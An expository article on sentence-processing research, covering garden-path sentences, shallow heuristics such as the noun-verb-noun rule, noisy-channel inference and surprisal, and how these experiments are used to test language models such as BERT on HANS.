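# Testing language models with sentence-processing experiments: shallow heuristics, rational inference and grammatical analysis

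## What sentence-processing experiments measure, and what can be measured in a language model

Sentence processing is the branch of psycholinguistics that studies how people understand sentences as they hear or read them. Since the 1970s, researchers have written sentences that cause trouble at a known word and recorded where readers slow down, go back or misunderstand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word of a text. Researchers now give them many of the same sentences to find out how they arrive at an interpretation and whether people do so in the same way.

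A correct answer reveals little about how the reader reached it. Suppose a reader, human or machine, sees "The dog bit the postman" and then the question "Who was bitten?" A reader who has analysed the grammar will answer "the postman", because English puts the biter before the verb and the bitten after it. So will a reader who has only noticed the words "dog", "bit" and "postman", because dogs bite postmen far more often than the reverse.

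Ordinary text is full of such sentences. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took subjects, verbs and objects from naturally occurring sentences, removed the grammatical endings and shuffled the order. They then asked 484 speakers of English and Russian which of the two nouns named the one acting. Random guessing would give 50%. The English speakers were right about 89% of the time and the Russian speakers about 87%, and a neural network trained on a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. Grammatical cues are therefore indispensable in at most 10 to 15% of such sentences. The estimate covers only clauses with two full nouns, and inferring roles from the words alone would work less well for the complex relations in a long sentence. But a system with no grammar could answer nearly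 nine in ten "who did what" questions about clauses like these. Mahowald and colleagues saw this as a likely explanation for why models trained on text with scrambled word order lost only a few percentage points on many language tasks, which was a puzzle at the time.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by using sentences for which the two routes give different answers. In "The postman bit the dog", a reader who follows the grammar will take the postman to be the biter, while one who guesses will choose the dog. This sentence and the original form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test, here the order of the nouns. A system that ignores order must name the same victim for both, so it gets one of them wrong.

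Passing does not establish a full grammatical analysis, because the cruder rule "the first noun is the one who acts" is also enough to pass. A passive such as "The postman was bitten by the dog" is needed to expose that rule. Psycholinguists call such a rule a shallow heuristic, meaning one that assigns an interpretation from part of the input, such as word order or plausibility. Failing does not prove ignorance of grammar either. A reader may have settled for an interpretation that was good enough for the task, or may have decided that the writer mixed up the nouns, which psycholinguists call noisy-channel inference.

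### Garden-path sentences

Other test sentences exploit the fact that people do not wait for the full stop. They interpret each word as it comes, and so they can commit themselves too early. A garden-path sentence has a beginning that favours one grammatical analysis and a later word, the disambiguating word, that rules it out. Three types have supplied most of the data. The examples below shorten those of Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*

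| Type | Garden-path sentence | Unambiguous control |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb/reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. |
| Noun phrase/sentential complement | The girl found the lamb remained calm. | The girl found that the lamb remained calm. |
| Noun phrase/zero complement | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm. |

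The disambiguating word in every row is "remained". In the first sentence, readers initially take "fed" as the main verb, with the girl feeding the lamb. But "remained" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the girl", so "fed the lamb" must be a relative clause with "who was" omitted, meaning that somebody served the girl lamb. In the second, "the lamb" seems to be the object of "found", but the complement of "found" is a whole clause (the girl found that the lamb remained). In the third, readers are inclined to take "the lamb" as the object of "attacked", but "attacked" has no object there (a "zero complement") and "the lamb" begins the main clause. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) traces the first type to Thomas Bever's work of 1970 and the other two to Lyn Frazier's of 1979.

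Each control contains the same disambiguating word followed by the same continuation, so if readers spend longer on "remained" in the garden-path version, the ambiguity caused the delay rather than the word itself. Researchers disagree about what readers do during the extra time. Wagers and Dillon (2025), in *Sentence Processing*, describe two broad views. In the first, readers pursue a main analysis, notice that it has failed and replace it (reanalysis). In the second, they weigh many analyses at once, and the difficulty comes from the low probability of the disambiguating word.

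### What researchers record in people

Comprehension questions are the most direct measure of how a reader understood a sentence, but a wrong answer can have more than one cause. After reading "While the team trained the striker wondered whether the damage would heal", people often answer yes to "Did the team train the striker?" The grammar does not support that answer, so a yes seems to be left over from a first, mistaken analysis. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, list other possible causes. The reader may have been inattentive and guessed. In the paper's statistical model, such guesses split evenly between yes and no, so inattention on one trial in ten produces a wrong answer on one in twenty. The reader may also have parsed the sentence correctly and then reasoned that a team probably does train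 its striker.

An acceptability rating rules out that last possibility. Participants judge whether the sentence is well formed, either by accepting or rejecting it or by rating it on a scale, and a belief about football teams gives them no reason to reject it. However, ratings do not show what the participant took the sentence to mean.

Both measures are taken after the sentence is over. To measure difficulty during the sentence, many laboratories use self-paced reading, in which a participant presses a key to reveal each word, the previous word turns into dashes, and the computer records the time between presses. The method is cheap and works with thousands of people, but participants cannot look back, and a single reading time combines everything that happens at a word. (A variant called the Maze makes participants choose at each step between a word that continues the sentence and one that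 does not.) Eye-tracking gives a more detailed record. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, showed 368 people whole sentences and recorded their fixations, the moments when the eye rests on a word, and their regressions, the jumps back to earlier words. This let them distinguish times when a reader lingered on the disambiguating word and then moved on from times when the reader went back to reread.

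Electrodes on the scalp add a measure that requires no key press or eye movement. Researchers average the brain's electrical response to a word over many presentations so that unrelated activity cancels out. *Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017) describes the two responses that matter most for sentences. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is large when the word does not fit the meaning, as in "I take my coffee with cream and dog". A simple grammatical error such as "All turtles have four leg" does not produce it. The P600 is a positive wave at roughly 500 to 800 milliseconds that grows when a word makes the sentence ungrammatical or forces a less preferred structure on it.

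A P600 alone does not show that a reader has detected a grammatical error. For some years, researchers treated the N400 as a measure of meaning and the P600 as a measure of grammar. But *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* recounts that sentences reversing who did what produced a P600, even when they were grammatical. One such sentence is the Dutch equivalent of "the javelin has the athletes thrown", which is absurd but grammatical.

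### What researchers can read out of a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this with a neural network whose numerical weights, often billions of them, come from training on large amounts of text. Researchers can examine the probabilities, the model's written answers to questions, and the network's internal states.

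Researchers usually convert the probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. To use invented numbers for the first row of the table, suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/64 (6 bits) after "The girl who was fed the lamb" and 1/1,024 (10 bits) after "The girl fed the lamb". The word's surprisal is 4 bits higher in the garden-path version because it is 16 times less probable there.

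*Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, explains why such a difference can be evidence about grammar. The word "remained" can follow only if "fed the lamb" is a relative clause, so its probability is roughly the probability of that structure times the probability of the word given that structure. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal is the sum of one part for the structure and one for the choice of word. In the control, "who was" makes the relative clause certain, so all 6 bits come from the choice of word. If "remained" is equally likely in both versions given the relative clause, the 4 extra bits come from the structure, so the model's predictions give the relative clause a weight of 1 in 16. A single pair could show this difference by chance, so researchers average over many sentences constructed in the same way.

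The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, and the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair should have the lower total. Critics have objected that if probability tracked grammaticality, some threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and none does. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) answers that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, so a grammatical sentence about an outlandish event can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about the weather. This rules out a general threshold, but minimal pairs can still be informative when the two sentences have similar messages. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" have different messages. Comparing their probabilities shows which event is more likely to appear in text, but finding out whom a model takes to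 be the biter requires a different measurement.

The most obvious way to test a language model is to ask it about a sentence. This resembles what human participants do, and people and models can be given the same question. But to answer, the model has to understand the instructions and judge the sentence as well as process it. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that the models of that time did worse when prompted than when their probabilities were measured directly. They warned against concluding that a model lacks some knowledge because it fails when prompted.

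That warning still holds for small models, but newer results for larger ones differ. Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (October 2026) compared the two methods on 17 openly available models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The sentences in each of the 282 test pairs differed in which word was emphasised. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model assigned the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better that way than their probabilities suggested. Pasternak attributes this to models seldom producing emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences low and noisy. In a second experiment he replaced capitals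 and italics with random strings of symbols, and accuracy by probability fell proportionally further than accuracy by forced choice, as his explanation predicts. Neither method is the definitive measure of what a model knows, so a result that appears with only one of them needs an explanation before further work relies on it.

Internal states are the numbers a network computes as it processes each word. Researchers can check whether these numbers distinguish, for example, the one who acts from the one acted on, and can alter them to see whether the output changes. This requires access to the network, but companies do not publish the weights of many leading models, and some also restrict access to probabilities. For the strongest commercial systems, researchers may therefore have only the model's answers to prompts.

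### Being good at sentences and being like people

This research addresses two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how people process sentences, and for this the model is a convenient source of word probabilities. The second is whether the model itself processes sentences as people do or just processes them well. Suppose a model's surprisal predicts a much smaller slowdown at "remained" than readers show. Human difficulty may involve more than prediction, or it may come entirely from prediction, with the model's predictions differing from people's. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen describe both possibilities, and the model has not misunderstood the sentence in either case.

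A model can differ from people because it is more accurate. For years, language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that this relationship reversed from about 2022, because words were more predictable to the newer models than to readers. One reason is that the models have seen far more text. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times that number. Such a model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't expect it. Another reason is that the network keeps earlier words available without decay, while people forget them. A model that processes a garden-path sentence without difficulty may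 thus read very well and still be a poor model of a human reader. Shared mistakes are also better evidence that people and models use the same method than shared right answers, which are weak evidence because many methods lead to the right answer.

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to both people and models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how neurons, or the units of an artificial network, carry out those steps. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil both add up prices, so they agree at the computational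 level, but they do the addition in quite different ways.

The levels also bear on the dispute over garden paths, because Wagers and Dillon suggest that reanalysis may be an algorithmic theory and surprisal a computational one, in which case both could be true of the same reader. If a language model agreed with people on every answer, that would show that the two compute the same thing, but not whether they compute it in the same way. Psychologists have long used reaction times and patterns of error to infer how people arrive at their answers. Ku and colleagues observe that when a company keeps a network closed, researchers are back in the position psychologists were in before they had modern tools for recording the brain.

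## The case for shallow heuristics

People may interpret many sentences using shallow heuristics, and complete the grammatical analysis later or not at all. The best-known heuristic, which goes back to Bever (1970), treats the first noun in a simple sentence as the agent (the one who acts) and the next noun as the patient (the one acted on). This noun-verb-noun rule fails on passives because it ignores "was" and "by".

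### Misunderstood passives

In 2003 the psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira tested whether adults make the mistakes that the rule predicts. College students listened to short sentences and after each one named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, describe the four sentence types she used:

| Sentence type | Example | Does the first noun name the agent? |
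|---|---|---|
| Active | The dog bit the man. | Yes |
| Subject cleft | It was the dog that bit the man. | Yes |
| Passive | The man was bitten by the dog. | No |
| Object cleft | It was the man that the dog bit. | No |

Each type also appeared with the nouns swapped, so that the man bit the dog. *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik) gives the approximate accuracy across Ferreira's three experiments. Listeners were right 96% of the time when the agent came first, whether or not the event was plausible. When the patient came first, they were right 86% of the time for plausible events and 72% for implausible ones. Listeners who misinterpreted "The dog was bitten by the man" tended to name the dog as the biter.

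Ferreira explained these numbers with two rules, the noun-verb-noun rule and a plausibility rule that picks the reading that best fits knowledge of the world. For "The man was bitten by the dog", only the noun-verb-noun rule gives the wrong answer. For "The dog was bitten by the man", both rules do, and the error rate doubles. For "The man bit the dog", only the plausibility rule is wrong and accuracy hardly suffers, so the students must rely more on the noun-verb-noun rule. The rarity of passives in English does not explain the errors, because subject clefts are much rarer and the students understood them perfectly, as Ferreira and Patson (2007) point out in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*. But students using only these two rules would get nearly every implausible passive wrong, and Ferreira's students got almost three in four right. She therefore assumed that they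 also analyse the grammar and that this analysis usually prevails.

Christianson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 of the sentences and a different question. After "The angler was caught by the fish", for example, participants saw "Catcher = fish?" and pressed yes or no. The 72 participants whose data they analysed answered correctly for 80% of passives and 86% of actives, and for 79% of implausible sentences and 88% of plausible ones. Both differences appeared only when the question was about the agent. This is hard for the theory to explain, because a listener who has swapped the two roles should get the patient wrong as well. Christianson and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the new form of question.

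Their participants also described a drawing after each question, and people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. The participants produced more passives after plausible passives, as expected, but also after implausible actives such as "The fish caught the angler". The passive "The fish was caught by the angler" keeps the nouns in the same order but describes a plausible event. If listeners had mentally changed the active into this passive, plausibility influenced the grammar they assigned as well as their answers.

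Other psycholinguists think that listeners understand the passive correctly and make the mistake afterwards, when they have to search their memory for a "do-er" to answer the question. Bader and Meng, who proposed this in 2018, asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were plausible. Anyone who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting should call it plausible, but participants judged such sentences accurately.

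Cutter and colleagues looked for misreadings without asking readers about the sentence. Sixty younger and sixty older adults read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant" or its active counterpart, followed by a sentence in which either the peasant or the king rode home. Readers who had swapped the roles in the passive would think the king was still alive, so his ride home should disrupt their reading less after the passive than after the active. Reading times showed no such pattern in either age group. Burnsky and Staub, in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, side with Ferreira, based on two experiments in which participants completed sentences instead of answering questions about them.

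The size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers measure it. It is large when they ask people to name the "do-er", small with ordinary comprehension questions and absent from plausibility judgements. There is good evidence that quick rules affect people's answers, but weaker evidence that they determine the first interpretation. Faulty memory would be a less natural explanation for a language model's errors, because the model still has every word of the sentence available when it answers.

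### Interpretations that are good enough

Ferreira and Patson place these errors within a broader theory, good-enough processing. Listeners usually need to understand a sentence only well enough to reply, carry out an instruction or nod at the right moment, so an interpretation can serve the task even if it is wrong or incomplete. When asked how many of each type of animal Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. People also often retain part of their first reading of a garden-path sentence after rejecting it.

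Readers may also form what psycholinguists call an underspecified interpretation, which leaves a question open. If a sentence mentions the maid of a princess who scratched herself in public, the grammar allows either woman to have done the scratching. On the account that Swets et al. (2008) describe, a reader may understand that somebody scratched herself without ever deciding who. Anthony Sanford and Patrick Sturt argued in 2002 that leaving details out at first and filling them in only if they become relevant has a computational advantage. With "Mary and John saved $100", for instance, readers seem not to decide whether they saved $100 each or together until the text requires it.

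Shallow processing can also mean giving too much weight to a few neighbouring words. *Effects of merely local syntactic coherence on sentence processing* (Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson, 2004) studied sentences such as "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team". Here, the opposing team tossed the player a frisbee. By themselves, the words "the player tossed a frisbee" could be a sentence in which the player does the tossing. The full sentence rules out that reading because "the player" is already the object of "smiled at", so a reader who followed the grammar of the whole sentence would never consider it.

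For comparison, Tabor and colleagues replaced "tossed" with "thrown", which cannot be the main verb of "the player thrown a frisbee". In a self-paced reading task, people read more slowly between the verb and "by" when the verb was "tossed". The difference disappeared when "who was" came before the verb, so "tossed" was not simply a harder word. The interpretation excluded by the grammar evidently interfered, but slower reading does not show that anyone ended up misinterpreting the sentence.

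Ferreira and Patson describe another experiment in which a local string did affect the final judgement. Participants accepted ungrammatical sentences such as "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant" on about a third of trials, far more often than they accepted other ungrammatical sentences. "Fixed" needs an object and "hit" needs a subject, and "the car" cannot be both. But "Katie fixed the car" is grammatical by itself, and participants went back to reread those words.

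### Why a fallible rule can be efficient

Ferreira and Patson argue that people use rules that sometimes fail because conversation leaves little time for anything else. When people can set the pace of a difficult garden-path sentence, they may spend more than a second on the last word or two. A listener who did that in conversation would fall further behind the speaker each time. Ferreira and Patson draw on research on decision-making by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who argued that a system with limited time and resources does better by using a few simple rules than by consulting every relevant fact. The rules are also usually right. Mahowald and colleagues found that people could work out who did what from shuffled words almost nine times in ten, which suggests that listeners lose little by neglecting the grammar.

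Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, turn this trade-off between speed and accuracy into a formula. The probability that a reader adopts interpretation *w* of input *x* after time *t* is

p(w | x) ∝ p₀(w) · e^(−λ₀ · t · d(w, x))

Here p₀(w) is how strongly the reader expected *w* beforehand, d(w, x) measures how far *w* departs from what is on the page, and λ₀ is a constant that sets how quickly the penalty for departures grows. At time zero the exponential equals 1, so the reader's interpretation depends only on expectations. As time passes, the formula penalises departures more heavily, until only the accurate interpretation remains.

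Li and Futrell's example is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". Before the reader processes the last word, the most probable interpretation is "story". After brief processing it is "anecdote", which is expected and close in form to the word on the page. Only longer processing yields "antidote", so a reader who stops early may settle on "anecdote", which is wrong but makes sense. The formula, using expectations from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, reproduced the pattern of N400 and P600 responses in two experiments, although Li and Futrell set one of its parameters by visual inspection.

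If shallow processing saves effort, people should process more deeply when they have a reason to. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) tested this by showing participants a short text twice and asking them to spot a word that had changed. Participants represented a word's meaning in more detail when the word was in focus, that is, when the text presented it as the important new information. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues call devices with this effect "attention capturers" in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*. The task matters too. Asami and Sugawara (2024) write in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* that misinterpretations are uncommon in work such as proofreading and more likely when a task strains memory.

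### Three shallow rules in early language models

Language models can learn shallow rules from their training data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave the classic demonstration with HANS, a test of natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs.

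McCoy and colleagues first wrote down three rules that a model might learn from these pairs. The examples show where each fails:

| Rule | The premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
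| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They then checked whether these rules would work on MNLI. The dataset contained 2,158 pairs that supported the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so a model using the rule would be right on 89% of the relevant pairs. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negative premise and a positive hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with another shallow rule, which is to answer "no" when the premise contains "not".

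Next, they wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, which gives the right answer in five of them and the wrong answer in the other five. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test required.

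Finally, they trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The best was BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four almost always answered correctly when the rule and the grammar agreed. When the two disagreed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the models, SPINN, was given a grammatical analysis of every sentence and still failed most of these items.

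BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. It had done well on earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. But it never rejected "The lawyer saw the doctor" as a conclusion from "The doctor saw the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned from MNLI how to apply its knowledge of subjects and objects to inference.

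Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed the problem, except in one model that could not represent word order. However, when McCoy and colleagues left out the pairs in which a passive premise does entail the hypothesis, BERT got every one of those wrong at test. The passives that remained in training had all required the answer no, so BERT had apparently replaced one shallow rule with another, answering no to passives.

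The four models are now old, and they learned inference from a single set of examples in which the rules usually gave the right answer. Current chatbots answer such questions without that training. Asami and Sugawara cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues that found shallow rules in models such as GPT-2 when they were given only a few examples in the prompt, but those models are outdated too. There appear to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so we can't tell from this test whether they use these rules.

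### What the view predicts

A reader or model that relies on shallow rules should make errors mainly on sentences where the rules and the grammar give different interpretations, as happened on HANS. It should also be largely insensitive to function words such as "was", "by", "if" and "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing its nouns and verbs.

*“Understanding” and prediction* (Ettinger, 2022) presents evidence that language models of that period relied on shallow heuristics. BERT preferred "bird" to "tree" as the continuation of "A robin is a", and adding "not" did little to change its preferences. In another test, models had to name the capital of Sebastian's country after reading that he lived in France. Adding that Rowan lived in Indonesia and Daniel in Chile made them much less accurate. Ettinger argues that a system trained on prediction learns to rely on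 related and recently mentioned words because they are usually a good guide to what comes next.

Critics can object that researchers can attribute any error to a heuristic after it has happened. For example, Ferreira's word-order rule can explain why one listener misunderstands a plausible passive, and the plausibility rule can explain why another misunderstands an implausible active. With enough rules, no mistake could count against the theory. Defenders reply that researchers must fix each rule in advance and use it to predict which sentences will cause errors, as McCoy and colleagues did.

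A rule stated this way can be wrong, or only partly right. The lexical overlap rule predicts that BERT should fail equally on all pairs that contradict the rule. BERT got 0% when subject and object changed places, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so it was not following that rule alone. In *A good-enough representation is not good enough*, Koring reports experiments that also challenge the noun-verb-noun rule, because listeners sometimes found it difficult to reach the interpretation that the rule should supply.

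Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, tested a more specific prediction. If the correct and swapped readings of a passive compete, a more plausible swapped reading should cause more errors, even when the correct reading is just as plausible. The prediction held for sentences like "The dog was bitten by the man" but failed for "The customer was thanked by the clerk", where either person could well have thanked the other. Chantavarin concluded that people commit to one reading and reconsider it only if something seems wrong, which would make plausibility a check on the first reading.

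Engineers and psycholinguists can judge the same behaviour differently. McCoy and colleagues saw reliance on the three rules as a defect that better training data should remove. Asami and Sugawara consider it too hasty to call such reliance a flaw, because people use rules of thumb too and a model that shares them may be more human-like. But the model would have to make its errors on the same kinds of sentences as people. On HANS, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, and they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%). The models were nearly perfect when the answer was yes and close to zero when it was no. Asami and Sugawara's own participants did lean towards yes when a question reused the words of a sentence, though far less than the models had.

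## The case for rational inference

People misspeak, leave out words and mishear, so the words that reach a listener are not always the ones the speaker meant to send. A listener who takes an odd sentence to mean something sensible may therefore be making a good guess about the speaker's intention, not failing to analyse the grammar. This is noisy-channel inference, and the name comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A rational listener considers the sentences that the speaker might have intended and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

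P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener compares candidates by working out the product on the right for each. P(intended), the prior, is high for sentences that describe ordinary events in common grammatical structures. P(received | intended) is the probability that the candidate would have turned into the words received. It depends on the listener's noise model, a set of beliefs about which errors are likely.

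### A worked example

Taken literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the mother handed her daughter over to a candle. But if the writer dropped a "to", the intended sentence was "The mother gave the candle to the daughter". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people intend the sensible sentence 1,000 times as often as the absurd one. The preferred reading then depends on how careless the reader thinks writers are:

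| Chance of an error | Weight of the literal reading | Weight of the reading with "to" | Preferred reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | "to" was dropped (91%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 0.9999 ≈ 1 | 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 | literal (91%) |

The preference flips at an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, where the error is as rare as the absurd message.

The same arithmetic shows why a reader should not correct every absurd sentence. "The ball kicked the girl" makes sense if the writer dropped "was" and "by" from "The ball was kicked by the girl". If each omission has an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000. With the same prior, the reader should prefer the literal meaning by ten to one.

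### Do readers weigh errors this way?

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested this with five alternations, pairs of constructions that can describe the same event. They exchanged the nouns to make sentences that were absurd as written but only a word or two away from a sensible one:

| Absurd sentence | Sensible sentence it could have come from | Errors required |
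|---|---|---|
| The ball kicked the girl. | The ball was kicked by the girl. | two words dropped |
| The table jumped onto a cat. | Onto the table jumped a cat. | one dropped, one added |
| The businessman benefited the tax law. | The businessman benefited from the tax law. | one dropped |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | one dropped |
| The cook baked a cake Lucy. | The cook baked a cake for Lucy. | one dropped |

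Each alternation also supplied absurd sentences of the opposite kind. For example, "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" makes sense if the writer added "to" by accident. After each sentence, participants answered a question such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" A reader who answers yes to this question has corrected the sentence. For "The ball kicked the girl", the question was whether the ball kicked something or someone, and yes is the literal answer. A general habit of answering yes therefore could not produce the results.

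*Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports that participants took the absurd sentences literally 93.4% of the time when a sensible reading required assuming two errors, but only 56.1% of the time when it required assuming one. A simple plausibility rule does not predict this gap, because a ball that kicks is no more sensible than a candle that receives a daughter.

Three further predictions distinguish the account from such a rule. One is that readers should suspect a dropped word more readily than an added one. A writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could add any word in the language, so any particular addition is much less likely. Participants answered literally 46.0% of the time when the sensible reading required assuming a dropped word and 66.1% of the time when it required assuming an added one.

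Readers should also correct more when they have reason to think the writer is careless. Gibson and his colleagues put errors into 30 of the 60 unrelated sentences that surrounded the test items, and literal answers to the one-error sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. Finally, readers should correct less if the writer seems to mean absurd things. When the share of implausible sentences rose from 10 in 80 to 50 in 160, literal answers rose from 56.1% to 72.6%. The result with added errors counts against a simpler explanation of this rise, that a run of absurd sentences makes people read more carefully. A run of errors ought to have the same effect, but it made literal answers rarer.

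The rational-inference account fits Ferreira's experiments less well. Her listeners misinterpreted more than a quarter of implausible passives, while Gibson's participants seldom misinterpreted such sentences. Inferring that words were dropped or added cannot explain both results unless Ferreira's task of naming a "do-er" itself introduces errors.

Gibson describes another kind of evidence, from an experiment that measured brain responses in 24 participants. The sentence about the storyteller's amusing anecdote ended in a wrong word instead of "anecdote". "Hearse" produced an N400 but no P600. "Anecdotes", which is wrong only in number, produced a P600, and "antidote" produced both. Gibson proposes that the P600 appears when the reader can find a correction. "Antidote" and "anecdotes" are both close to "anecdote", but no suitable word is close to "hearse".

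### Surprisal as a change of belief

A reader who is uncertain about a sentence's grammatical structure can make the same kind of inference word by word. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), Hale modelled a reader who keeps every analysis the grammar allows, each with its own probability. Every new word rules some out. Hale proposed that a word is difficult to the extent that it eliminates probable analyses, and he measured this with surprisal.

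Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, arrived at the same quantity by asking how far a word shifts the reader's beliefs. The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

size of update = Σ P(T | context, word) × log₂ [ P(T | context, word) / P(T | context) ]

T runs over the possible analyses. The formula divides each analysis's new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages these logarithms, weighting each by the analysis's new probability.

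If each analysis specifies every word of the sentence, it either fits the new word or does not. Analyses that do not fit get a probability of zero and drop out of the sum. The probabilities of the rest must add up to 1, so Bayes' rule divides each by the same number, P(word | context). The fraction in the square brackets is therefore 1/P(word | context) for every remaining analysis. Since the terms being averaged are identical, the update is −log₂ P(word | context), the word's surprisal.

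In the invented example from earlier, "remained" has a probability of 1/1,024 after "The girl fed the lamb". The analyses compatible with that word together had a probability of 1/1,024 before the reader saw it. Each becomes 1,024 times as probable afterward, an update of 10 bits. On this view, garden-path sentences are hard because readers have to change their beliefs a lot, and no separate process of reanalysis is necessary.

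Linking a change of belief to a delay in reading takes a further assumption. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) explains that Levy supposed the brain represents probabilities as levels of neural activity, so that a larger change of belief is also a larger physical change.

The derivation also assumes that an analysis determines exactly which words will appear, which is false if writers make errors. *The Cost of Information* (Hoover, 2024) illustrates the problem with typing errors. A particular misspelling has high surprisal because almost nobody predicts it, but a reader who immediately recognizes the intended word has little to revise. Hoover therefore proposes measuring difficulty by the size of the belief update, which equals surprisal only under simplifying assumptions.

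### Doubts about words already read

Tabor and colleagues found that readers slow down at "tossed" in "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team". One possible explanation is that readers are uncertain about the words. Tabor and colleagues instead attributed the slowdown to readers analysing a few neighbouring words in isolation, which a rational reader who is certain of every word would not do.

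Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, drops the assumption that readers are certain which words they have read. In "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", "at" is short and resembles "as", and replacing it with "as" gives an ordinary sentence. A rational reader who reaches "tossed" should therefore become less sure of having read "at" correctly. The reader might also suspect a missing word, as in "the player who tossed a frisbee". In Levy's model, this change of belief about the earlier words causes the difficulty. "Thrown" causes a much smaller change, because "The coach smiled as the player thrown a frisbee" is no better than the version with "at". Levy's reader thus uses the grammar of the whole sentence throughout, but has trouble at the same word as a reader who relied on neighbouring words.

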